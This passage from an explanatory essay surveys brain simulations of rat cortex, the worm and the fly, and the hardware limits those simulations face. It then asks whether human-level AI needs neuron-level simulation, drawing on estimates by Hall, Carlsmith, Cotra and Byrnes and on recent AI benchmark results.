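The Blue Brain Project put most of its effort into the detail of each cell. It filled a model of 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex with cells of 60 different shapes and tuned their ion channels until the cells behaved like those in laboratory recordings. No wiring map existed, so the program connected cells wherever an axon passed close enough to a dendrite, then removed connections until the density of synapses matched measurements. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of a living animal. When the team injected current to imitate signals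 from the whiskers, the model responded as real cortex does in experiments, with timing that matched to within milliseconds.

The guessed wiring was the project's most serious weakness. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the result was realistic only in a statistical sense. The simulations of the crab's stomach circuit also showed that different settings can produce similar activity, so a match with recordings doesn't prove that the model has the right mechanism. The choice of tests was slightly odd too, because the model represents cortex outside the main whisker area.

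A model of the mouse visual cortex shows that a simulation can match the brain well on one measure and poorly on another. Billeh and colleagues (2020), at the Allen Institute, simulated 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 point neurons and adjusted the connections to reproduce recordings from mice. The model matched different cell types' firing rates and preferred directions of moving stripes fairly well. A later study found that the pattern of electrical currents in the model differed from that in real cortex. The researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to improve the match.

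#### How human the human-scale networks are

The two human-scale simulations had simple neurons, and the machines still couldn't keep up with real time. The K computer could do 11.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and took 578 seconds to simulate one second of the cerebellum. For each neuron and each simulated second, it could therefore have done

11.3 × 10¹⁵ × 578 ÷ (68 × 10⁹) ≈ 96 million FLOPs

This is far more than the model's equations should require. Each neuron had four types of receptor and only about 80 synapses on average. Even if updating a neuron's voltage and receptors took 30 FLOPs for every 0.1-millisecond step, it would need only 300,000 FLOP/s, about a three-hundredth of the machine's capacity per neuron. Most of that capacity must have gone unused or been used for work other than solving the neuron equations.

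Lu and colleagues simulated as many neurons as the human brain has, but with only about 560 synapses each. The total number of synapses was between 5% and 48% of the usual estimates for a human brain. They based the wiring on brain scans made up of cubes 3 millimetres wide. An average cube contains about two million neurons, so the scans show roughly how strongly one cube connects to another, but almost nothing about which neuron connects to which.

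The team tuned the network to match its activity to brain scans of people judging pictures. The correlation with the real signal was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. The team then trained the network further to predict how people rated the emotional content of pictures. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the ratings, accounting for about 43% of the variation. This was the closest either human-scale network came to human behaviour, and it covered only one kind of judgement.

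Simulating as many neurons as a human has is therefore not enough to produce human-like behaviour. That conclusion is secure but fairly modest, since nobody would expect a computer chip to work if it had the right number of transistors connected almost at random. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations at this scale mainly as feasibility studies, intended to show that a supercomputer can run them. We can't learn from them what a correctly wired network would do. Nor can we learn whether simple neurons are good enough, since wrong connections alone would be enough to explain the missing behaviour.

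### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a better test because computing power is not the problem. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons by the usual count, or 300 by some others. If each neuron needed as much computation as the 639-compartment rat cell, the whole nervous system would need 2.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. One V100 graphics processor can do 400 times that.

Researchers have had a wiring map of the worm since 1986. It took 15 years to make and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles. Yet no simulation reproduces the worm's full behaviour, which includes searching for food, avoiding harmful temperatures and learning to associate smells with food. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling. In its current version, the simulated neurons send signals to the body but receive none from it.

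BAAIWorm, a worm simulation from 2024, connects 136 neurons with detailed shapes and 14 types of ion channel to a simulated body with 96 muscles. It moves in a zigzag guided by a chemical, as real worms do, and stops moving forward properly if the researchers remove its synapses or gap junctions. But the team could check only five of the neurons individually against electrical recordings. They inferred the settings of the others from similar cells and adjusted the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled recordings.

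#### What nobody has measured

The wiring map leaves out most of what a simulation needs. It doesn't give the strength of each synapse, or in many cases whether the synapse excites or inhibits. Researchers have recorded the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm uses values from other animals. The map combines data from several worms, and up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

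The worm also relies heavily on signals that no wiring map shows. It makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairings. Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from what researchers would predict from the anatomy, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses. No current worm simulation includes neuropeptides.

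Simeon and colleagues (2024) left out biological detail and trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict neural activity from recent activity. The networks could do this for about 20 seconds at most. Accuracy improved steadily with more data, and if that trend continued, predictions about six to nine times as long would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The trend may not hold that far, but it suggests that this approach too is short of data.

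All this supports the view that missing measurements hold back the worm simulations, but there are two other possible explanations. One is lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the long-time leader of OpenWorm has said that no single laboratory has all the skills needed for the worm. With more people and money, the measurements might exist by now. The other is that models of neurons and synapses leave out something essential, in which case better measurements at that level wouldn't be enough. Haspel and colleagues (2023) have proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of recording but could help decide between these explanations. If a simulation built on those measurements still failed, the model's level of detail would probably be the cause.

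Simulations of the worm may also reveal little about animals whose neurons spike, because most of the worm's neurons seem to send graded signals that rise and fall smoothly instead of firing spikes.

### The fly

Much simpler neuron models have done surprisingly well in the fruit fly. In 2024, a large collaboration published FlyWire, a nearly complete map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 130,000 to 140,000 neurons. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the map into a simulation of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Each connection's strength depended only on its number of synapses in the map, and the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

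The model had one adjustable number, which set how strongly every synapse affects the next cell. The team chose its value to match a single known response, so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 Hz, a motor neuron that extends the feeding tube fires at about 80% of its maximum rate.

They then tested the model by activating other taste neurons, or neurons that detect antennal movements, in the model. It predicted which neurons would respond, which ones the response depended on, and which could trigger feeding or grooming when activated. The researchers checked these predictions in real flies by imaging neurons, silencing them, or switching them on with light. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. The model also revealed that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. In a separate study, it helped identify the circuits that make a walking fly stop.

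The model needs very little computing. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds and about eight FLOPs per step for the voltage and synaptic currents, one neuron takes about 80,000 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of Hall's figure of a million. The whole brain takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a ten-thousandth of a V100's capacity.

#### How much the 91% means

Most of the 164 predictions concern which neurons take part in a response, which is easier to predict than the timing of their spikes. A score of 91% is hard to interpret without knowing how many a simple guess would get right. If most of the tested neurons did nothing, for example, a model that always predicted no response would score well. The tests also concentrated on two circuits that neuroscientists already understood well, one of which was used to calibrate the model. Philip Shiu also co-wrote the survey that reports the result.

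The model's neurons are silent until something activates them, although some real fly neurons fire constantly. It has no gap junctions, and it treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitatory transmitters. It wasn't built to show how a fly learns or how hunger changes its behaviour, and nobody has shown that it can control a whole fly.

Even so, the result is hard to explain if a neuron's detailed shape and chemistry are always essential. Earlier, in 2019 and 2022, two groups simulated about 15% of the fly's neurons, guessing the connections partly from how close the cells were to each other. One used integrate-and-fire neurons and the other used the more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model. Neither simulation could predict much about specific neurons or circuits. Comparing them with the newer model suggests that knowing the wiring matters more than modelling each cell in detail, although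 the comparison isn't controlled, since the newer model also covers far more of the brain.

A model of the fly's visual system supports the same conclusion. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 non-spiking neurons with wiring based on detailed maps of a small region. They trained the model to detect motion in film clips, and this training determined the properties of individual cell types, which they had not measured. The simulated neurons came to resemble real ones, including two well-studied types that respond to movement in particular directions. When the researchers changed the wiring or switched synapses between excitatory and inhibitory, the model did much worse.

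This result qualifies the lesson from the worm. If the wiring is accurate and researchers know what a circuit is for, training can estimate some of the values that haven't been measured. The approach is less promising for parts of the brain whose purpose nobody knows.

Fly studies also show that a simulation may behave correctly even if its neurons don't match the real ones. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated fly body with 102 ways of moving its joints and trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control it. The network was not modelled on the fly's brain, but it learned to walk and fly like a real fly, including making rapid turns. Cowley and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the courtship behaviour of male flies, including flies in which they had silenced particular neurons. The model's internal units had only a 35% correlation with the activity of the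 real neurons they represented.

### Current machines and the estimates

Current hardware can already supply the computing needed to simulate a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s, a range that includes Hall's figure. The low end is for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and the high end is for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron with five compartments and short-term changes at its synapses. Both models update everything at every time step, and neither can form lasting memories. Simulating the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would take about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which one current graphics processor can supply. It would also take 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A Blackwell Ultra, one of the largest such processors, has 0.288 terabytes, so four to seven of them would be needed to hold the simulation.

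If human neurons took as much computing as mouse neurons, simulating 86 billion of them would need 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, would in theory be enough, with a measured speed of 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect the five-compartment version to need a cluster about as capable as Colossus, xAI's 100,000-processor system for AI. Colossus can do about 10²⁰ FLOP/s at the lower precision that AI systems use. This speed is 100 times the roadmap's figure for spiking neurons, a hundredth of its figure for electrophysiology, and a hundred-thousandth of its figure for the metabolome.

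The roadmap's forecasts for computing speed have held up better than those for memory. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 billion would buy enough speed for level 4 that same year if they extrapolated from supercomputer prices, or in 2023 if they extrapolated from ordinary computers. El Capitan passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, and supercomputers of its kind typically cost about $600 million, so the slower forecast was nearly right. They also expected $1 million to buy the necessary 8,000 terabytes of memory by 2019. El Capitan has only two-thirds of that, although its memory is faster and more expensive than the kind they assumed.

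#### Why fast processors sit idle

Processors have improved much faster than the memory that supplies them with data. In 2004, the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer, had 10 terabytes of memory and a speed of 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. El Capitan is about 42,000 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of reading from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of moving data between chips by a factor of 1.4.

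This is a bigger problem for brain simulations than for many other programs because of the scattered memory access that slowed down the NEST simulator. Event-driven programs reduce the arithmetic by a few orders of magnitude, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but they still have to store every synapse. If an event-driven program needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 8,000 terabytes for a human brain, El Capitan could do the arithmetic 174 times faster than required but would not have enough memory.

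Programmers can sometimes save memory by doing more computing. Carlsmith reports that when Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation of a whole brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program recreated the brain's anatomy at every time step. This worked because a formula generated the connections in his model. A copy of a real brain would have to store its connections, because they follow no known formula.

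Another solution is to build chips that keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do nothing until a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or only about 110 synapses per neuron. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 75 such systems, but matching the number of synapses would take 780 to 7,800.

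#### What faster machines would run

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected that computing power and funding for scanning facilities would most likely hold back large simulations. They saw no obstacle at the time to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues named memory and communication between chips as the main hardware problems in simulating mammal brains, and lack of data as the more fundamental limit.

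For mammals, the first gap in the data is the wiring. Researchers have mapped at most one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in detail, about 0.2% of the whole. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging the complete mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people correct the automatic tracing would cost a further $7 billion to $21 billion. Software has since considerably reduced the need for correction. The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, contains some 16,000 cells, and the first release included only 104 that experts had fully checked.

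Even a complete map of a mammal's brain would not solve the problems that hold back simulations of the worm. Nobody can record every neuron in a living mouse, because light scatters before it reaches the deeper parts of the brain. Researchers would have to infer what each cell does from its shape and molecules, using rules learned from smaller animals. Some evidence suggests this could work, since one study of mouse cortex found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

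## Whether human-level AI needs neuron-level simulation

If a machine had to simulate a human brain to match it, human-level AI would have to wait for wiring maps and recordings that may be decades away. We can't determine whether simulation is necessary from how much computing it takes to simulate a neuron, because a much simpler program might do the neuron's job equally well.

### The argument for copying everything

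The argument for simulation is that the human brain is the only thing known to have human-level intelligence, and nobody knows which of its details produce that intelligence. A designer who leaves some out may leave out one that matters, so the safe course is to copy them all.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary debate, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a computer may never become generally intelligent unless it simulates the brain down to its neurotransmitters. One character suggests this and another objects that nobody would seriously argue it, but Yudkowsky insists that people do. He grants that copying a particular person might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters in detail. But general intelligence would require the same detail only if every one of those flows did useful work and no redesign could reduce that work, which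 he finds wildly improbable. He thinks it much more likely that some neglected process, such as the chemistry behind lasting changes to synapses, takes more computing than people had assumed.

Copying every detail of the brain should be enough, but that doesn't show that a machine with less detail would fail. Very few details may matter, even if nobody knows which ones. The argument for copying everything mainly shifts the burden of proof, and experts disagree about where that burden belongs. Carlsmith found that some, such as Markus Meister, start from simple models that have had some success and want a strong reason before they add detail. Others start from the full biology and want proof that a simplification keeps everything important. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation, thinks people should plan around the highest estimates while the matter is open. That is sensible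 for someone building a simulated worm, but Carlsmith separates how to do neuroscience from how to bet on where it will lead. A cautious research policy is little evidence of how much detail human-level AI is likely to need.

Other animals' brains may also be relevant. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, pointed to animals that evolved intelligence separately. The common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with only a primitive net of nerves, and an octopus's brain forms a ring around its gullet. Yet in a film Moravec describes, an octopus worked out how to uncork a bowl to reach the lobster inside. Birds do well on some learning tests that depend on the cortex in mammals, although they use other parts of the forebrain. These cases suggest that intelligence doesn't depend on the anatomy of the human brain, but they aren't evidence that intelligence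 is possible without neurons, since all these animals have them.

### Hall's three levels

Hall did not think AI had to copy neurons. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, he set out three levels of computing power that might be enough for human-level AI, each named after someone whose views it represented. The passage reappears in Foresight Institute's *HEPP*.

| Level | Operations per second | Assumption | When Hall expected cheap hardware |
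|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | Engineers will have to copy the brain's circuits at the level of neurons | Late 2020s |
| Moravec | 10¹³·⁵, or about 3 × 10¹³ | Programs can replace the brain's functions | About 2020 |
| Minsky | 10¹¹ | The best PCs of 2007 are already fast enough | 2007 |

For the Kurzweil level, Hall multiplied 100 billion neurons by 10,000 connections per neuron and 100 spikes per second. This gives 10¹⁷ operations per second, or a million for each neuron, the same as his later figure of one MIPS. But all three numbers were maximums, and he assumed the brain doesn't always run at full capacity, so he reduced the total to 10¹⁶. He regarded this level as a conservative baseline.

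Kurzweil's estimates varied more than Hall's label suggests. According to Carlsmith, he allowed up to 10¹⁹ calculations per second for simulating an individual's personality, with 1,000 calculations per spike to cover what dendrites do. His estimate of 10¹⁴ came from software that locates sounds, which doesn't copy neurons.

The Moravec level is halfway between the exponents 13 and 14, which Hall took from Moravec's books. Moravec assumed that the brain does many things the hard way and that engineers can find shortcuts. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, kept insisting that existing computers were adequate. Minsky's level is the speed of a good PC at the time, and the passage gives no calculation for it.

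In a comment two years after the book, Hall called the Moravec level his "own best guess at what it would take". That level is about a thousandth of the 3 × 10¹⁶ instructions per second that his mailing-list estimate implies for the whole brain. His one-MIPS figure described the work a neuron does, and he expected AI to need far less.

### Replacing the function

The argument that human-level AI doesn't need neuron-level simulation has three premises: abilities depend on what a circuit computes, not on how its cells compute it; people can find another program that does the same job; and that program will take less computing than a simulation of the cells.

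If the only aim is to match human abilities, the claim that those abilities depend only on turning inputs into outputs is close to true by definition. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out properties that may involve more than that, such as consciousness, moral status and being the same person as a particular human. Someone who cares about those properties might want a neuron-level simulation even if a simpler machine could do everything a person can.

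Finding another program is hard, at least if neuroscientists have to work out what each circuit computes. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods on a simulated 6502 microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting structure but not how the chip organises its processing. Perfect recordings of a brain might therefore not be enough to understand it. Nobody knows what task most brain circuits perform, outside the parts that deal with the senses and movement. If human-level AI required neuroscientists to decode the brain first, it might take as long to arrive as a simulation would.

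Machine learning lets people build something that does a job without understanding how the brain does it. Engineers choose a goal and supply data, and training adjusts the network's weights until it does the job. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computing and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Researchers can inspect every weight in the finished network but often can't explain how it works. So the argument doesn't depend on its premise about neuroscience.

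#### Why a replacement should take less computing

Even people who think neurons do a great deal of computing tend to accept that a program could do the same job with less. In the 2000 mailing-list debate, Hughes said he had never disputed that people would eventually compress the brain's functions. One reply to him gave spell-checking as an example of a task that brains do rather badly and a short program does fast.

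Chess is a more demanding example. Paul Christiano remarked in 2018 that a brain much smaller than an insect's is enough to play chess better than any human. To support this, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes noted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a network that plays superhuman chess probably has fewer than 50 million weights, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Chess may be an unusually favourable case, since evolution never prepared human brains for it. Christiano thought science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

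Yudkowsky gives more general reasons to expect that human-level AI needs less computing than a neuron-level simulation. A processor that does a billion steps in sequence can simulate a thousand slow units working in parallel, but the reverse isn't generally possible, because many calculations need the result of one step before they can start the next. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person does on the timescale of perception can take at most about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by using enormous numbers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, which has half or more of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow signals. If he is right, a computer with fast signals could skip most of the cerebellum's work. But his view is one of several hypotheses, and Yudkowsky's argument shows only that some reduction in computing must be possible,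 not how large it is.

How much computing a replacement saves also depends on how exact it has to be. Byrnes cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990s games console that ran at about 3 MHz. One programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly in real time on a 3 GHz PC, which is 1,000 times faster. Less faithful programs had run the same games in the 1990s on 25 MHz PCs, only about eight times as fast as the console. Some of these programs needed fixes for particular games, and the pictures sometimes differed slightly, but the games were playable.

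#### Birds and aeroplanes

Many writers on both sides compare AI with flight. Moravec says that birds, bats and insects proved flight was possible, and that engineers achieved it once they had engines with enough power for their weight. Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's complexity and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build, because evolution tends to produce complex, efficient things even when a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well or better.

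*Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms* points out, however, that the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds and tested simple models of lift in a wind tunnel. Their aeroplane kept the wing but left out the feathers and the flapping. This example supports learning from brains more than copying them. The comparison is limited because the Wrights could measure lift directly, and nobody has an equally simple quantity to measure for intelligence.

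### What faster hardware changes

Faster computers make brain simulation more feasible, but they also make it easier to build AI without it. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the computers of the day were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems. His standard computer was the KA10, which Hall later equated with a single neuron. Moravec thought this lack of computing power was distorting AI research. Brute-force solutions to most AI problems already existed, he argued, but they ran too slowly to try, so researchers spent years looking for efficient methods that might not exist.

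Spare computing power can take the place of ingenuity. AI researchers could write a program much more easily in interpreted Lisp than in careful machine code, but Moravec estimated that the Lisp program needed 10 to 100 times as many machines for the same job. In the *HEPP* passage, Hall similarly complained that researchers had wasted a huge effort on optimising before they had a working algorithm for general intelligence.

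A program that matches human abilities with very little computing may well exist, so simulation is unnecessary in principle. Whether people will find such a program before they can simulate a brain is a separate, practical question. If training neural networks had failed and the brain had been easy to measure, simulation might have been the quicker route to AI, despite the wasted computing. But anyone with enough processors can train a network, and most of the data needed to simulate a mammal's brain is still missing.

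Cost is another reason for replacement, since a method that needs a thousandth of the hardware becomes affordable much sooner. According to Moravec, the largest supercomputers were close to his estimate of the brain's computing power by 1998. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw no reason to use a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of real ones were available.

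Hall's levels also show that hardware alone does not produce human-level AI. In 2009 he noted that graphics processors offered a couple of trillion operations per second for about $500, which meant a hobbyist could afford the Moravec level. By 2023 a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, could do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, more than twice that level. Nobody has produced human-level AI on one. Hall's guess may still be right, because the hardware could be enough for a program that nobody has found yet.

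### Using the brain as a yardstick

An estimate of the brain's computing power can be useful even to people who don't plan to copy a brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used such estimates to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary by a supporter of the method, describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The forecast treats computing as the main bottleneck, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

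Cotra drew on Carlsmith's work to estimate how large an artificial network would have to be to rival the brain. She then estimated how many examples it would need to learn from and how much computing the training would take. She used trends in chip prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when that training would become affordable. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her method uses the brain to estimate roughly how big the network should be, but doesn't require the network to resemble a brain in any other way.

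Yudkowsky objected that a brain's use of resources is almost no guide to a machine's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argued that they use computing just as differently, and that comparing their computing sounds more reasonable only because we know less about it. In his view, the computing AI needs depends on how much people know about building it, and falls every year as they learn more. Biology provides a single data point about what evolution needed, using methods very unlike an engineer's.

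*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the same blog, concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up over the six years since her forecast, but that her date was too late. The main reason was that algorithms became about 200% more efficient each year, compared with the roughly 30% she expected. Her main source had measured progress on image recognition, where the computing needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold by 2019, and she assumed an even slower rate. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks. Effective computing, which counts both more hardware and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected 3.6-fold growth. With the corrected rates, Davidson's version of the model gives a date of 2030.

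This evidence partly supports both sides. Progress has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed, and the new kind of method that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, they cut it more than 700-fold in six years. A fixed number taken from biology can't be the requirement if the requirement falls that fast. It can still be a reasonable guess at the scale where human-level abilities appear, which is how Cotra used it.

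### How low the requirement could be

Byrnes makes one of the most detailed cases for a low computing requirement. He gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that researchers have known how to build such a system for about three years and have spent that time making it more efficient, and his estimate excludes the computing needed for training.

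Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second in the whole brain. He lowers the upper figure to 10¹⁴, because most neurons have fewer synapses than the large cells of the cortex and probably fire closer to 0.1 times a second than once. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for each arriving spike. Byrnes uses 1, partly because he finds it plausible that much of what dendrites do amounts to simple logic. That gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more than the gaming card can do. He would then divide by perhaps 100, because he expects running the brain's learning algorithms directly to take less computing than simulating neurons that run them. He admits he has no justification for the 100, and he treats 10¹⁴ as a safe upper limit without it.

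Memory is the weaker part of the case. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, despite its 100 trillion synapses. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The card could read that much only ten times a second, and could no longer hold it all in its own memory. Byrnes kept his original probabilities. He argues that a person uses only a small part of what they know at any moment. That may be true, but his machine would then have to find the right part quickly.

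Others put the requirement much higher or much lower. In early 2023 the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually fit general intelligence onto a 1995 home computer, though Byrnes knows of no written argument for that claim. All these figures are guesses about programs that don't exist, so they are weaker evidence of what is possible than a working system is.

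### What current systems do without simulated neurons

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are the best available test of whether human-level AI needs neuron-level simulation, because they were developed by training rather than by copying brains. As far as their makers have disclosed, they still consist mostly of simple weighted-sum units, with no spikes, branching dendrites or cell chemistry.

Carlsmith's (2020) examples of human cognitive tasks included writing code to solve a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students. Systems without simulated neurons now do work of this kind. The research group METR measures how long a skilled person takes on the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. That time was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. *Task-Completion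 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts it at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

AI has improved even faster at mathematics. In July 2025, when Epoch AI released Tier 4 of its FrontierMath test, a set of research-level problems, the best system solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026.

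These tests may overstate machines' abilities, because software and mathematics have answers that a computer can check, which makes them easy to train for. Byrnes thought the main human advantage was the ability to figure out how to do something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 tests this more directly by putting a system into small game-like worlds without telling it the rules. People can solve all of them. In March 2026 the best AI score was 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a score of 62.7% for Astra on the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, and its score is still clearly below human performance. But the gap shrank by more than half in six months with no added biological detail, which is hard to explain if learning in unfamiliar situations requires simulated neurons.

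#### The computing behind one model

The companies with the strongest models rarely publish how large they are, so it is easier to work with one whose size is known. Mistral Large 4, a language model from the French company Mistral, uses 49 billion parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition:

49 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 FLOPs ≈ 10¹¹ FLOPs per token

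The model needs about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens per second, which is much faster than anyone speaks. Hall's estimate for the brain, 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, is 6,000 times as high, and Carlsmith's median of 10¹⁵ is 200 times as high. Dividing the model's FLOP/s by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives about 60 FLOP/s per neuron. A PC at Hall's Minsky level could produce one token per second if it could hold the parameters in memory, but no PC in 2007 could hold them.

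The main limit of this comparison is that Mistral Large 4 can't do everything a person can, so it doesn't show that 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s is enough for human-level AI. The comparison also leaves out the arithmetic for relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. Many systems work through a hard problem by producing thousands of tokens or running many copies at once, and 6,000 copies would bring the total up to Hall's figure. Still, Mistral Large 4 can write, translate and program with a tiny fraction of the computing that Hall's estimate implies for a brain.

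Training gives a less flattering result for machines. Thirty years is about 950 million seconds, so a brain running at Hall's rate would do

3 × 10¹⁶ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

by the age of 30. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives about 10²³ FLOPs for the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, which is 300 times less. It also reports that the raw computing available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. If the largest training runs kept pace, they would have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs by 2026, seven times Hall's figure for 30 years. Using Carlsmith's median for the brain, they would be about 200 times the total for a 30-year-old.

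Cotra expected something like this. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts the training estimate based on a human lifetime at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP and Cotra's median at 10²⁸. She gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%, and things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts.

### What the doubters think is missing

Some prominent researchers doubt that systems like these will reach human level. According to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra has general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Marcus has long wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and LeCun wants systems that learn how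 the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. Neither alternative involves simulating neurons. If they are right, AI needs different algorithms or data.

Researchers who now say that human-level AI strictly requires biological detail are hard to find. *Why Brains Beat AI* comes fairly close, arguing from the brain's biology that complexity, plasticity and social learning still give it an edge. But it concludes only that AI may progress more slowly than some people fear. Plasticity, for example, lets a brain keep learning throughout life, while most AI models stop changing their weights once training ends. A program can change its weights at any time, but it is hard to do so without damaging what it has already learned. Engineers might solve that with a better learning rule.

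The brain's energy efficiency is a poor argument for simulating neurons. A single AI processor can draw several hundred watts, compared with 20 for a brain. Much of the difference comes from moving data. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, Jacob Cannell notes that graphics processors in 2022 could do about 1,000 low-precision operations in the time it took to fetch one byte from memory. A synapse stores its weight where it uses it. A simulation of neurons on an ordinary chip would not have this advantage. Chips that work more like brains might have it, whether or not they simulated a brain.

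The brain's ability to learn from little data is a better reason to take biology seriously, because an accurate simulation would share it. According to Carlsmith, AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, trained on nearly five million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The computing needed for learning differs in a similar way. Byrnes points out that raising a person to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computing of one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio.

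Most of the possible explanations don't involve the inner workings of cells. Evolution may have given the brain built-in structure, equivalent to millions of lifetimes of training, that engineers are missing. Byrnes mostly rejects this, and thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error. The brain may also have far more capacity than it needs for what it stores, and larger networks tend to learn more from each example. Or its synapses may follow a learning rule that nobody has identified. Cellular detail would then matter to scientists looking for the rule, but once they found it, a program could apply it without simulating the cell's chemistry.

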